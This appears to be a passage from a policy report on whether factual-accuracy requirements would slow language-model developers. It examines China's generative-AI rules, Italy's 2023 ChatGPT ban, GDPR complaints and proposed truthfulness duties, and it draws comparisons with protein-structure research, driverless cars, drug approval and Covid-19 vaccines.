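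The final text exempted companies and universities that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. It also narrowed the security assessment, much as a group of seven Chinese scholars had proposed. MERICS's *China's censors back down on generative AI* attributes these changes to comments from industry and experts, and to the government's wish to compete in a field where American export controls had already made advanced chips hard to get. The CAC issued the draft alone, but six other bodies, including the ministries of science and industry, joined it in issuing the final text. Regulators dropped the accuracy requirement before anyone could test it, partly because of fears that it would slow development.

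### Waiting for approval

Chinese companies still had to wait before they could open chatbots to everyone. The search company Baidu unveiled its Ernie Bot on 16 March 2023 and opened it to the public on 31 August, 24 weeks later. The Star's *Baidu, SenseTime among first firms to win China AI approval* (2023) reports that the CAC approved a handful of companies at the same time. DW's *China* (2023) reports that two younger companies, Baichuan and Zhipu AI, opened their chatbots just after Baidu.

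Chinese companies kept developing their models while they waited for approval to release them to the public. Free Malaysia Today's *Baidu AI bot gets Chinese regulatory OK* (2023) describes how Baidu built Ernie into its search engine and other products during the wait, and how Chinese companies launched dozens of models but held back their public chatbots. Fortune (2023) reports that in June Baidu claimed Ernie was better overall than the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT and better than GPT-4 at several tasks in Chinese, citing a test by a state newspaper for the comparison with GPT-4. In August, according to Engadget's *Baidu opens up its ERNIE generative AI to the public*, Baidu said that its training system processed data three times as fast as in March and that Ernie could now analyse data and accept images. These are Baidu's claims about its own product, but they suggest that its research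 continued during the wait.

JW Insights reports that Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, expected post-release feedback from hundreds of millions of users to improve the underlying model and let Baidu update Ernie much faster, though he was promoting a product when he said so.

The wait can be turned into a speed advantage in the same way as the earlier holds. If Baidu had needed 24 months to build Ernie, a rival that didn't have to wait the five and a half months would have had

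s = 29.5/24 ≈ 1.23

for the first product. That is an upper limit for the effect of the approval process, because Baidu was also improving Ernie during those months and might not have opened it to everyone in March anyway.

Accuracy can explain only part of the wait, since the regulators were mainly concerned with other things. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, February 2024) describes how the CAC turned a register of algorithms into something more like a licensing system. The agency withheld its acceptance until it was satisfied that a model was safe, at first through informal discussions with each company. In October 2023, a Chinese standards body proposed explicit tests. More than 90% of a model's answers to questions on sensitive subjects, such as ideology, politics, race and gender, would have to be acceptable. The proposal also limited how many of these questions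 a model could refuse, so a company couldn't pass by building a chatbot that refused them all.

CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* describes a test with a set of questions, a pass mark and a limit on abstention, all of which an accuracy requirement would need. But a chatbot passed by avoiding 31 listed risks, most of which concern political content, discrimination, commercial misconduct and the rights of individuals. The list includes inaccuracy only for services where mistakes are especially dangerous, such as medical information, so an ordinary chatbot could invent a date or a book title and still pass.

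The standards body published a final version in early 2024. That version set the terms of the security assessment that the July 2023 rules required, according to SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards.

### Whether Chinese models fell behind

Chinese models were behind American ones before the rules took effect, and they have mostly stayed behind since. But the gap has not widened as a large speed disadvantage would imply. According to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, the lead of the best American model over the best Chinese one on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 17.5 percentage points at the end of 2023 to 0.3 a year later. In mathematics it fell from 24.3 points to 1.6, and in programming from 31.6 to 3.7.

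Gaps in test scores shrink partly because the best models approach the maximum score, so it is more useful to measure the gap in time. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated from its capabilities index that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

Suppose the rules had made Chinese developers four times slower from GPT-4's release in March 2023. By January 2026, 34 months later, they would have made eight and a half months of progress at the American rate, and the gap would have grown by more than two years. The largest gap Epoch reports is much smaller. A modest slowdown would be harder to detect. If Chinese developers had been 1.1 times slower, the gap would have grown by about three months, well within the range Epoch reports.

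The comparison is still poor evidence about accuracy requirements, mainly because China never enforced a strict one. The rule that took effect on 15 August 2023 required providers to take measures to improve accuracy, and it didn't apply to research that stayed private. Zhang (2024) considers Chinese AI regulation lenient in general and worries that this could lead to accidents. Toner's prediction about training data remains untested because the CAC softened that clause too.

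American export controls probably held Chinese developers back more than the rules on chatbots did. The controls began in October 2022, so they cover the whole period. Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and it had never been short of money.

Chinese developers kept up partly because they could study and adapt models whose weights Meta and others had published. OpenAI and Anthropic have also accused Chinese companies of training on answers from the two American firms' models. A worldwide rule would remove this help, because the leading developers' models would be waiting for approval too. The small gap between Chinese and leading models is therefore better evidence about a national accuracy requirement than about a worldwide one.

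The rules may also have steered development instead of slowing it. In the DigiChina collection, Rogier Creemers predicted that Chinese services would become more specialised, with chatbots built into cars and household goods, where people seldom ask about politics. Zac Haluza expected developers to aim for "safe zones" such as industrial and administrative tools. MERICS cites an early example, Huawei's Pangu 3.0 of July 2023, a set of models for industrial jobs such as finding faults in railway freight carriages. An accuracy requirement for public chatbots could likewise push companies towards business customers.

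### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). This law requires personal data to be accurate, and organisations must take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data. It covers only statements about identifiable people, so a chatbot that invents a chemical reaction doesn't break it.

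On 30 March 2023, the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. One of its grounds was that ChatGPT's answers did not always match the facts, so OpenAI was processing inaccurate personal data. The Garante also said that OpenAI hadn't told people how it used their data, had no evident legal basis for collecting so much of it for training, and didn't check users' ages. A leak of some users' conversations and payment details ten days earlier had drawn attention to the service.

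OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy the next day. In April, the Garante listed the conditions for its return. On accuracy, OpenAI had to let people ask it to correct false statements about them, or to delete the statements if correction was technically impossible. OpenAI replied that correction was impossible for the time being and offered deletion. It also published more information about how it used data, let people object to having their data used for training, and asked Italian users to confirm their age. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, four weeks after it went offline.

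OpenAI therefore responded to the accuracy demand by providing a form, and ChatGPT continued to produce false statements. Nothing suggests that the company stopped or slowed its training, and ChatGPT stayed available in every other country where OpenAI offered it. The episode shows that a regulator can take a leading chatbot off the market within a day, but not how long OpenAI would have needed to make ChatGPT accurate, because the Garante didn't insist on that.

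In December 2024, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. Its announcement cited the unreported data leak, the lack of a legal basis for training on personal data, poor transparency and missing age checks, but not inaccuracy. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it would appeal.

### Complaints from individuals

The campaign group noyb has tried to get the GDPR's accuracy rule enforced more strictly. In April 2024 it complained to the Austrian data protection authority that ChatGPT kept giving the wrong birthday for a public figure. OpenAI had said it couldn't correct the date and could block it only by also blocking other information about the person.

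The second complaint, in Norway in March 2025, was much more serious. When a man asked ChatGPT what it knew about him, it invented a story that he had murdered his children (Li, Yi and Chen, *Beyond Accuracy*, 2025). By the time noyb complained, ChatGPT could search the web and no longer repeated the story, but noyb argued that the false information might still be in the model. Neither complaint is known to have led to an order that kept a model off the market.

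European regulators generally treat accuracy as something to manage. Li and colleagues cite guidance from the Swedish authority that recommends looking up sources before answering, setting confidence thresholds and having people review the output. Confidence thresholds resemble an abstention standard, but the guidance is advice on complying with a personal data law, and a company can follow it after release.

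Li and colleagues oppose making accuracy the centre of regulation. They argue that people check a chatbot less as it becomes more accurate, which makes its remaining errors more dangerous, along with its ability to mislead without stating anything false. This is a reasonable warning about what accuracy tests miss, but a weaker argument for releasing models that fail them. Li and colleagues also say they don't oppose improving accuracy in itself.

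### Proposals for a duty of truthfulness

Researchers have proposed more careful rules than the Chinese draft. Owain Evans, who helped write the TruthfulQA test, proposed one with Cotton-Barratt and other colleagues in *Truthful AI* (2021). It would have required AI systems to avoid "negligent falsehoods", meaning statements that an AI system of the time should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. A system could stay silent, since the rule didn't require it to volunteer truths.

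Evans and colleagues proposed institutions to assess systems before and after deployment. For instance, one could test and certify a model before release, while another could judge complaints about particular statements later. Only the first would be an accuracy requirement in the sense used here. The definition of negligence also limits how much such a requirement could slow developers, because they would only have to do what is currently feasible. In 2022 they might have had to use the methods that already made InstructGPT more truthful than GPT-3, with a higher standard as better methods appeared. A company would then wait months to apply known methods, rather than years for somebody to invent new ones. Evans and colleagues also expected truthful systems to earn more trust, so developers would gain something from complying.

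They stress the danger that political interests could capture the bodies that decide what is true and use them for censorship and propaganda. The Chinese draft illustrates this danger, because the same article required generated content to be true and to reflect "Socialist Core Values", and the same regulator would have enforced both requirements.

A later proposal concerns smaller errors. In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) use the term "careless speech" for confident answers with subtle inaccuracies, oversimplifications or missing points of view. They consider these more dangerous than obvious hallucinations because even experts may miss them. They surveyed European law and found few duties to tell the truth. These mostly bind particular professions or state institutions, and their practical requirements tend to be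 vague.

Wachter and colleagues propose a new legal duty covering companies that provide general-purpose language models and the commercial products built on them. Providers would have to reduce careless speech, align their models with reliable sources, and draw on a wider range of those sources. The most promising legal precedent they found is a German case in which the Federal Court of Justice held Google liable for defamatory autocomplete suggestions. Google's responsibility began once somebody told it about the problem, so a duty built on the same principle would operate mainly after release.

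They also doubt that developers could remove every falsehood before release, because that would require checking a model against a complete and widely accepted body of truth, which doesn't exist. They mention partial remedies, including better-chosen training data, outside audits, long-term feedback from experts, and perhaps smaller models. Some of these take time, and smaller models would reverse the usual trend in development. But a duty to reduce a harm doesn't set a level of accuracy that a model must reach, so a company could release a model while still working on the problem. The objection that such a duty would stifle innovation is therefore much weaker than it was against the Chinese draft.

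### The law in late 2026

By October 2026, no major jurisdiction had a law in force that made the release of a general-purpose language model depend on its factual accuracy. China comes closest. The 2024 safety requirements became the basis of a national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025, according to CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The "GB/T" in the standard's number marks it as recommended, and CSET considers it unclear how far the authorities can enforce its stricter measures. China's legislature has a comprehensive AI law on its 2026 work plan, but Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* notes that no official draft has appeared.

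The European Union's AI Act will require "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, to reach an appropriate level of accuracy before they go on sale. The EU has postponed this requirement until December 2027 at the earliest. A general chatbot doesn't count as high-risk just because it invents facts. Li and colleagues describe US regulation as a patchwork of consumer protection, competition and sectoral rules, with no coherent safeguard against hallucination.

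Companies have dealt with inaccuracy by warning their users. Wachter and colleagues collected the notices that appeared beside the leading chatbots. OpenAI warned that ChatGPT "may produce inaccurate information about people, places or facts", and Google advised people to double-check Gemini's answers. Such a notice would not have satisfied an accuracy requirement for releasing either product.

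## How much time safety steps take in other fields

No government has enforced a strict accuracy requirement for language models, so nobody has observed how much delay one would cause. Protein research, driverless cars and medicines allow rough comparisons, because researchers there have measured how much faster people work when they hurry, or companies have had to spend years showing that a product was reliable before selling it widely.

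### Racing to publish protein structures

In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied whether scientists do hastier and worse work when they fear that another team will publish first. They used the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of three-dimensional protein models that records dates and standard measures of quality. Structural biologists make these models to learn a protein's shape, which its function depends on. They usually grow crystals of the protein, fire X-rays at them and fit a model to the resulting pattern.

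Hill and Stein couldn't observe that fear directly, so they started from the idea that important projects attract more rivals. They predicted how often other scientists would cite each structure, using only facts available before the work began, such as the type of protein, the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about it. They call this prediction the project's potential. It is a rough guide, explaining only about 18% of the variation in citations.

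The researchers measured speed as the time between collecting the X-ray data and uploading the finished structure. Their quality score combines how detailed the X-ray data are, how well the model fits data set aside for checking, and how many implausible angles the protein's backbone has.

Hill and Stein compared projects at the 90th percentile of potential with projects at the 10th. The high-potential projects were about 60% more likely to involve two teams racing to publish the same structure. Scientists finished the high-potential projects about two and a half months sooner, and the quality of those projects was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

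High-potential proteins might be harder to work on, so Hill and Stein used structural genomics groups as a comparison. These publicly funded teams try to cover as many kinds of protein as possible and seldom compete to publish, and they spent slightly longer on high-potential proteins. Using them as a baseline, Hill and Stein estimate that competition made the other laboratories more than four months faster and lowered quality by 0.4 standard deviations. In a survey experiment, they also asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project, either with or without a likely rival, and say how long they would take to finish it.

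The table expresses these results as a speed advantage, s.

| Comparison | Less competition | More competition | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-potential and high-potential projects | 1.8 years | 1.6 years | 1.13 |
| The same, after subtracting the pattern in structural genomics | 1.8 years | 1.44 years | 1.25 |
| Survey about an imagined project | 17 months | 11 months | 1.55 |

Even these modest values may overstate the time scientists saved by taking less care, because people who fear a rival can also work longer hours or put other projects aside. In the survey, scientists facing a likely rival planned to take about a third less time, but their score for planned checks, such as repeating key experiments, fell by only 3.4%. The archive also leaves out the time scientists spend growing crystals, which is often the slowest step, so the ratio for a whole project could be higher or lower.

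Hurrying also slowed the field later, because improving a poor structure usually takes a new crystal and a new experiment. Hill and Stein give the example of a biologist who could produce a good structure in a year or a rough one in six months. If she chooses the rough one, somebody else then needs a full year to produce the good one. The good structure, which drug designers may need, therefore arrives after 18 months instead of 12, so s is about 0.67 for that result.

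On average, the first improvement to a structure in the archive came 3.1 years after the original. Hill and Stein estimate that scientists have spent between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion redoing structures since 1971. Some of that work might have happened even without racing.

Language models are easier to repair because a developer can tune a finished model, as OpenAI did with GPT-3, without retraining it from scratch. The scientists also chose how careful to be, whereas an accuracy requirement could demand far more care than any of them would choose. The study is therefore better evidence of how people respond to rivals than of how long it would take to meet a strict standard.

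*Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) found that teams that lost a race received 21% fewer citations. This suggests that people will hurry even when coming second still brings most of the reward. Structural biologists once had an informal rule that reduced the pressure. If one team had grown crystals of a protein, others usually let that team finish the structure without competing. The rule broke down as the field grew and fewer unsolved structures remained, so a voluntary accuracy standard might also break down in a crowded industry.

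### Driverless cars

A driverless car can kill somebody, so regulators have demanded more evidence before release than they have for chatbots. California, for example, requires separate permits for testing with a person behind the wheel, testing without one and carrying paying passengers.

Waymo began as a Google project in 2009 and opened a fully driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix, Arizona, in October 2020. Cruise, a company founded in 2013 that General Motors later bought, began offering driverless rides to the public in San Francisco in February 2022. Waymo took almost 12 years to reach that point and Cruise a little over eight, a ratio of about 1.4. That ratio is a poor estimate of s, because Cruise started later and could use better sensors and software from the beginning.

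The companies differed more in how they expanded. Waymo spent years in Phoenix before it carried paying passengers without a driver in San Francisco. By autumn 2023, Cruise was operating driverless cars in San Francisco, Phoenix, Austin and Houston and preparing to enter several more cities.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise then stopped running its driverless cars nationwide. In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business after spending more than $10 billion on it, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

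Cruise comes closer than any chatbot developer to the disaster in the race model, in which a careless company loses everything it has gained. The business closed, so Cruise lost the benefit of any time it had saved. But the case doesn't show that a few more months of tests would have prevented the closure. The crash followed an unusual chain of events, and Cruise made matters worse by failing to give regulators a full account of it.

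Waymo's rides meanwhile increased from 10,000 a week in May 2023 to 250,000 a week in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*. Waymo (2026) reports that its cars had driven more than 220 million miles without a human driver by the end of March 2026. Its figures for individual areas add up to about 271 million miles by the end of June, so the cars drove roughly 4 million miles a week between those dates.

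Waymo calculates that over that distance its cars were in 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have been in the same areas. That is 55 fewer crashes, or about three instead of about 58. These are the company's own figures, although a peer-reviewed journal accepted Waymo's analysis of the first 56.7 million miles. Quartz (2026) reports that the cars are also limited to city roads that Waymo has already mapped.

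Waymo's record doesn't show whether regulators should have let it start sooner. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, researchers at the American think tank RAND, tried to answer that question in advance by modelling 500 possible futures for their report *The Enemy of Good*. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes their work. The table shows two of those futures.

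| | Release when 10% safer than human drivers | Wait until nearly perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Cars become nearly perfect | 2035 | 2040 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In the example in the first two rows, a strict rule delays the sale of the cars by 20 years but the arrival of nearly perfect cars by only five. Counting from 2017, when RAND published the work, buyers wait 3 years under the looser rule and 23 under the strict one, a ratio of about 7.7. Nearly perfect cars take 18 years under the looser rule and 23 under the strict one, a ratio of about 1.3.

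These dates are assumptions, and the first proved wrong, since nobody could buy such a car in 2020. In the model, early release improves the technology because cars get better by driving more miles. It also saves lives because even slightly safer cars replace human drivers, who killed tens of thousands of Americans a year. In the long run, early release saved more lives in every future that Kalra and Groves examined. This held even when the alternative was waiting until the cars were 75% safer, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives*.

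Kalra nevertheless thought the right moment was probably between the two extremes, because a public backlash after one crash could stop the whole industry. The Cruise crash ended Cruise's driverless service, but Waymo kept going. RAND discloses that Kalra's spouse was president of a company developing autonomous vehicles, and says he had no influence on the report.

The argument for early release is weaker for language models, because they learn mainly from existing text. There is also no figure comparable to the number of road deaths to weigh against the harm done by chatbots' false answers.

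Testing a self-driving car's safety is also much harder than measuring a language model's accuracy, and it takes far longer. Road tests would take decades or longer to prove that a car was safe before release, according to *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save hundreds of thousands of lives* (2017). The death rate on American roads is a little more than one per 100 million miles. By the same 3/n rule that limits what a perfect score on a set of questions can prove, a company would need about 270 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars' death rate was no higher. Waymo reached that distance in mid-2026, more than five years after opening to the public.

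### Medicines

The rules for medicines are much closer to an accuracy requirement, because a company generally can't sell a new drug until a regulator is satisfied that it is safe and effective. The company first tests the drug in the laboratory and on animals. It then gives the drug to a small group of people to check for dangerous effects, to a larger group of patients to find a suitable dose, and finally to hundreds or thousands of patients to see whether it works. The human trials often take six to eight years, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American regulator, typically takes about another year to review the results.

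In round numbers, suppose the early work takes four years and the trials and review take eight. A company that could skip the trials and the review would have

s = (4 + 8)/4 = 3.

A speed advantage close to the factor of four is therefore plausible in a field where companies must prove that every product works. But roughly nine out of ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market, many because they don't work. A company that skipped the trials would mostly be selling drugs that would have failed them. Companies use the trials to learn which drugs are worth keeping, so much of the eight years goes to research they would need anyway.

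Drug trials are slow partly for reasons that don't apply to language models. Doctors have to recruit patients, treat them and wait to see whether they recover, whereas a date in a chatbot's answer can be checked as soon as the chatbot gives it. The law also restricts experiments on people long before a drug goes on sale, but an accuracy requirement for release would not cover a developer's internal use of its model.

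The review alone makes much less difference. In 1992, Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to hire more reviewers, and in return the agency agreed to meet deadlines. Over the next decade, the typical review time fell from about two years to about one. For a drug that would otherwise take 13 years to reach patients, saving one year gives s = 13/12, or about 1.08.

The FDA gained much of this speed by hiring more people, without dropping the checks. But the deadlines may have done some harm. In 2008, Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved shortly before a deadline went on to have more safety problems than other drugs. The FDA disputed their data. A regulator of language models might face the same pressure if it had to judge every new model within a few weeks.

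### Covid-19 vaccines and overlapping steps

A new vaccine usually takes around ten years to develop. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised the vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech on 2 December, less than 11 months later. The companies still ran a large trial, with about 44,000 participants, about half of whom received the vaccine.

Pfizer and BioNTech saved time on their COVID-19 vaccine by starting each step before the previous one had finished. They combined the second and third phases of their trial and began manufacturing doses before they knew whether the vaccine worked. Regulators examined the data as it arrived instead of waiting for a complete application. Overlapping the steps explains only part of the speed, because the companies also benefited from years of earlier research, large government orders, and a pandemic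 that quickly infected enough trial participants to show whether the vaccine worked.

Some steps take time however much money a company spends. In October 2020, the FDA asked vaccine makers to follow at least half of their trial participants for about two months after the last dose. Even then, 22,000 vaccinated people were too few to reveal a side effect that occurs less often than about once in 7,000 people. Doctors identified a rare inflammation of the heart only after millions of people had received the vaccines. Regulators had put off part of the safety work until after release, rather than skipping it or overlapping it with other steps.

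Hill and Stein mention that AstraZeneca accidentally gave half doses to some people in its vaccine trial, probably because of extreme time pressure. To correct the mistake, the company would have had to recruit new volunteers and start almost from scratch.

The time saved by overlapping is easy to calculate. Suppose a product takes T months to build and C months to check, and the company can do a share f of the checking while it builds. A careful company then needs T + (1 − f)C months and a careless one needs T, so

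s = 1 + (1 − f) × C/T.

The table applies this to a product that takes 24 months to build and 12 to check.

| Share of checks done while building | Careful company's total | Careless company's total | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36 months | 24 months | 1.5 |
| Half | 30 months | 24 months | 1.25 |
| Three-quarters | 27 months | 24 months | 1.125 |

Every careful company in the table does the full 12 months of checks. The speed advantage falls because the checks run alongside other work. This overlap costs more, since a company may pay for work it has to throw away. If the Pfizer vaccine had failed its trial, the doses already in storage would have been worthless.

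A language model developer can do much of the accuracy work while a large model is still training. It can write the factual tests, use smaller models to try ways of making a model decline to answer when unsure, and measure the accuracy of early versions. It has to repeat the tests on the finished model, but that takes days at most. If known methods are good enough to meet the standard, a careful developer need not fall far behind a careless one, even if the accuracy work takes many months in total.

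Overlapping the steps doesn't help if nobody knows how to meet the standard. In 1984, the US health secretary hoped that an HIV vaccine would be ready for testing in about two years. Four decades and many large trials later, no regulator had approved one. If a rule in 2022 had barred general-purpose chatbots from ever inventing a fact, their developers would have been in a similar position, because nobody had yet found a way to prevent it.
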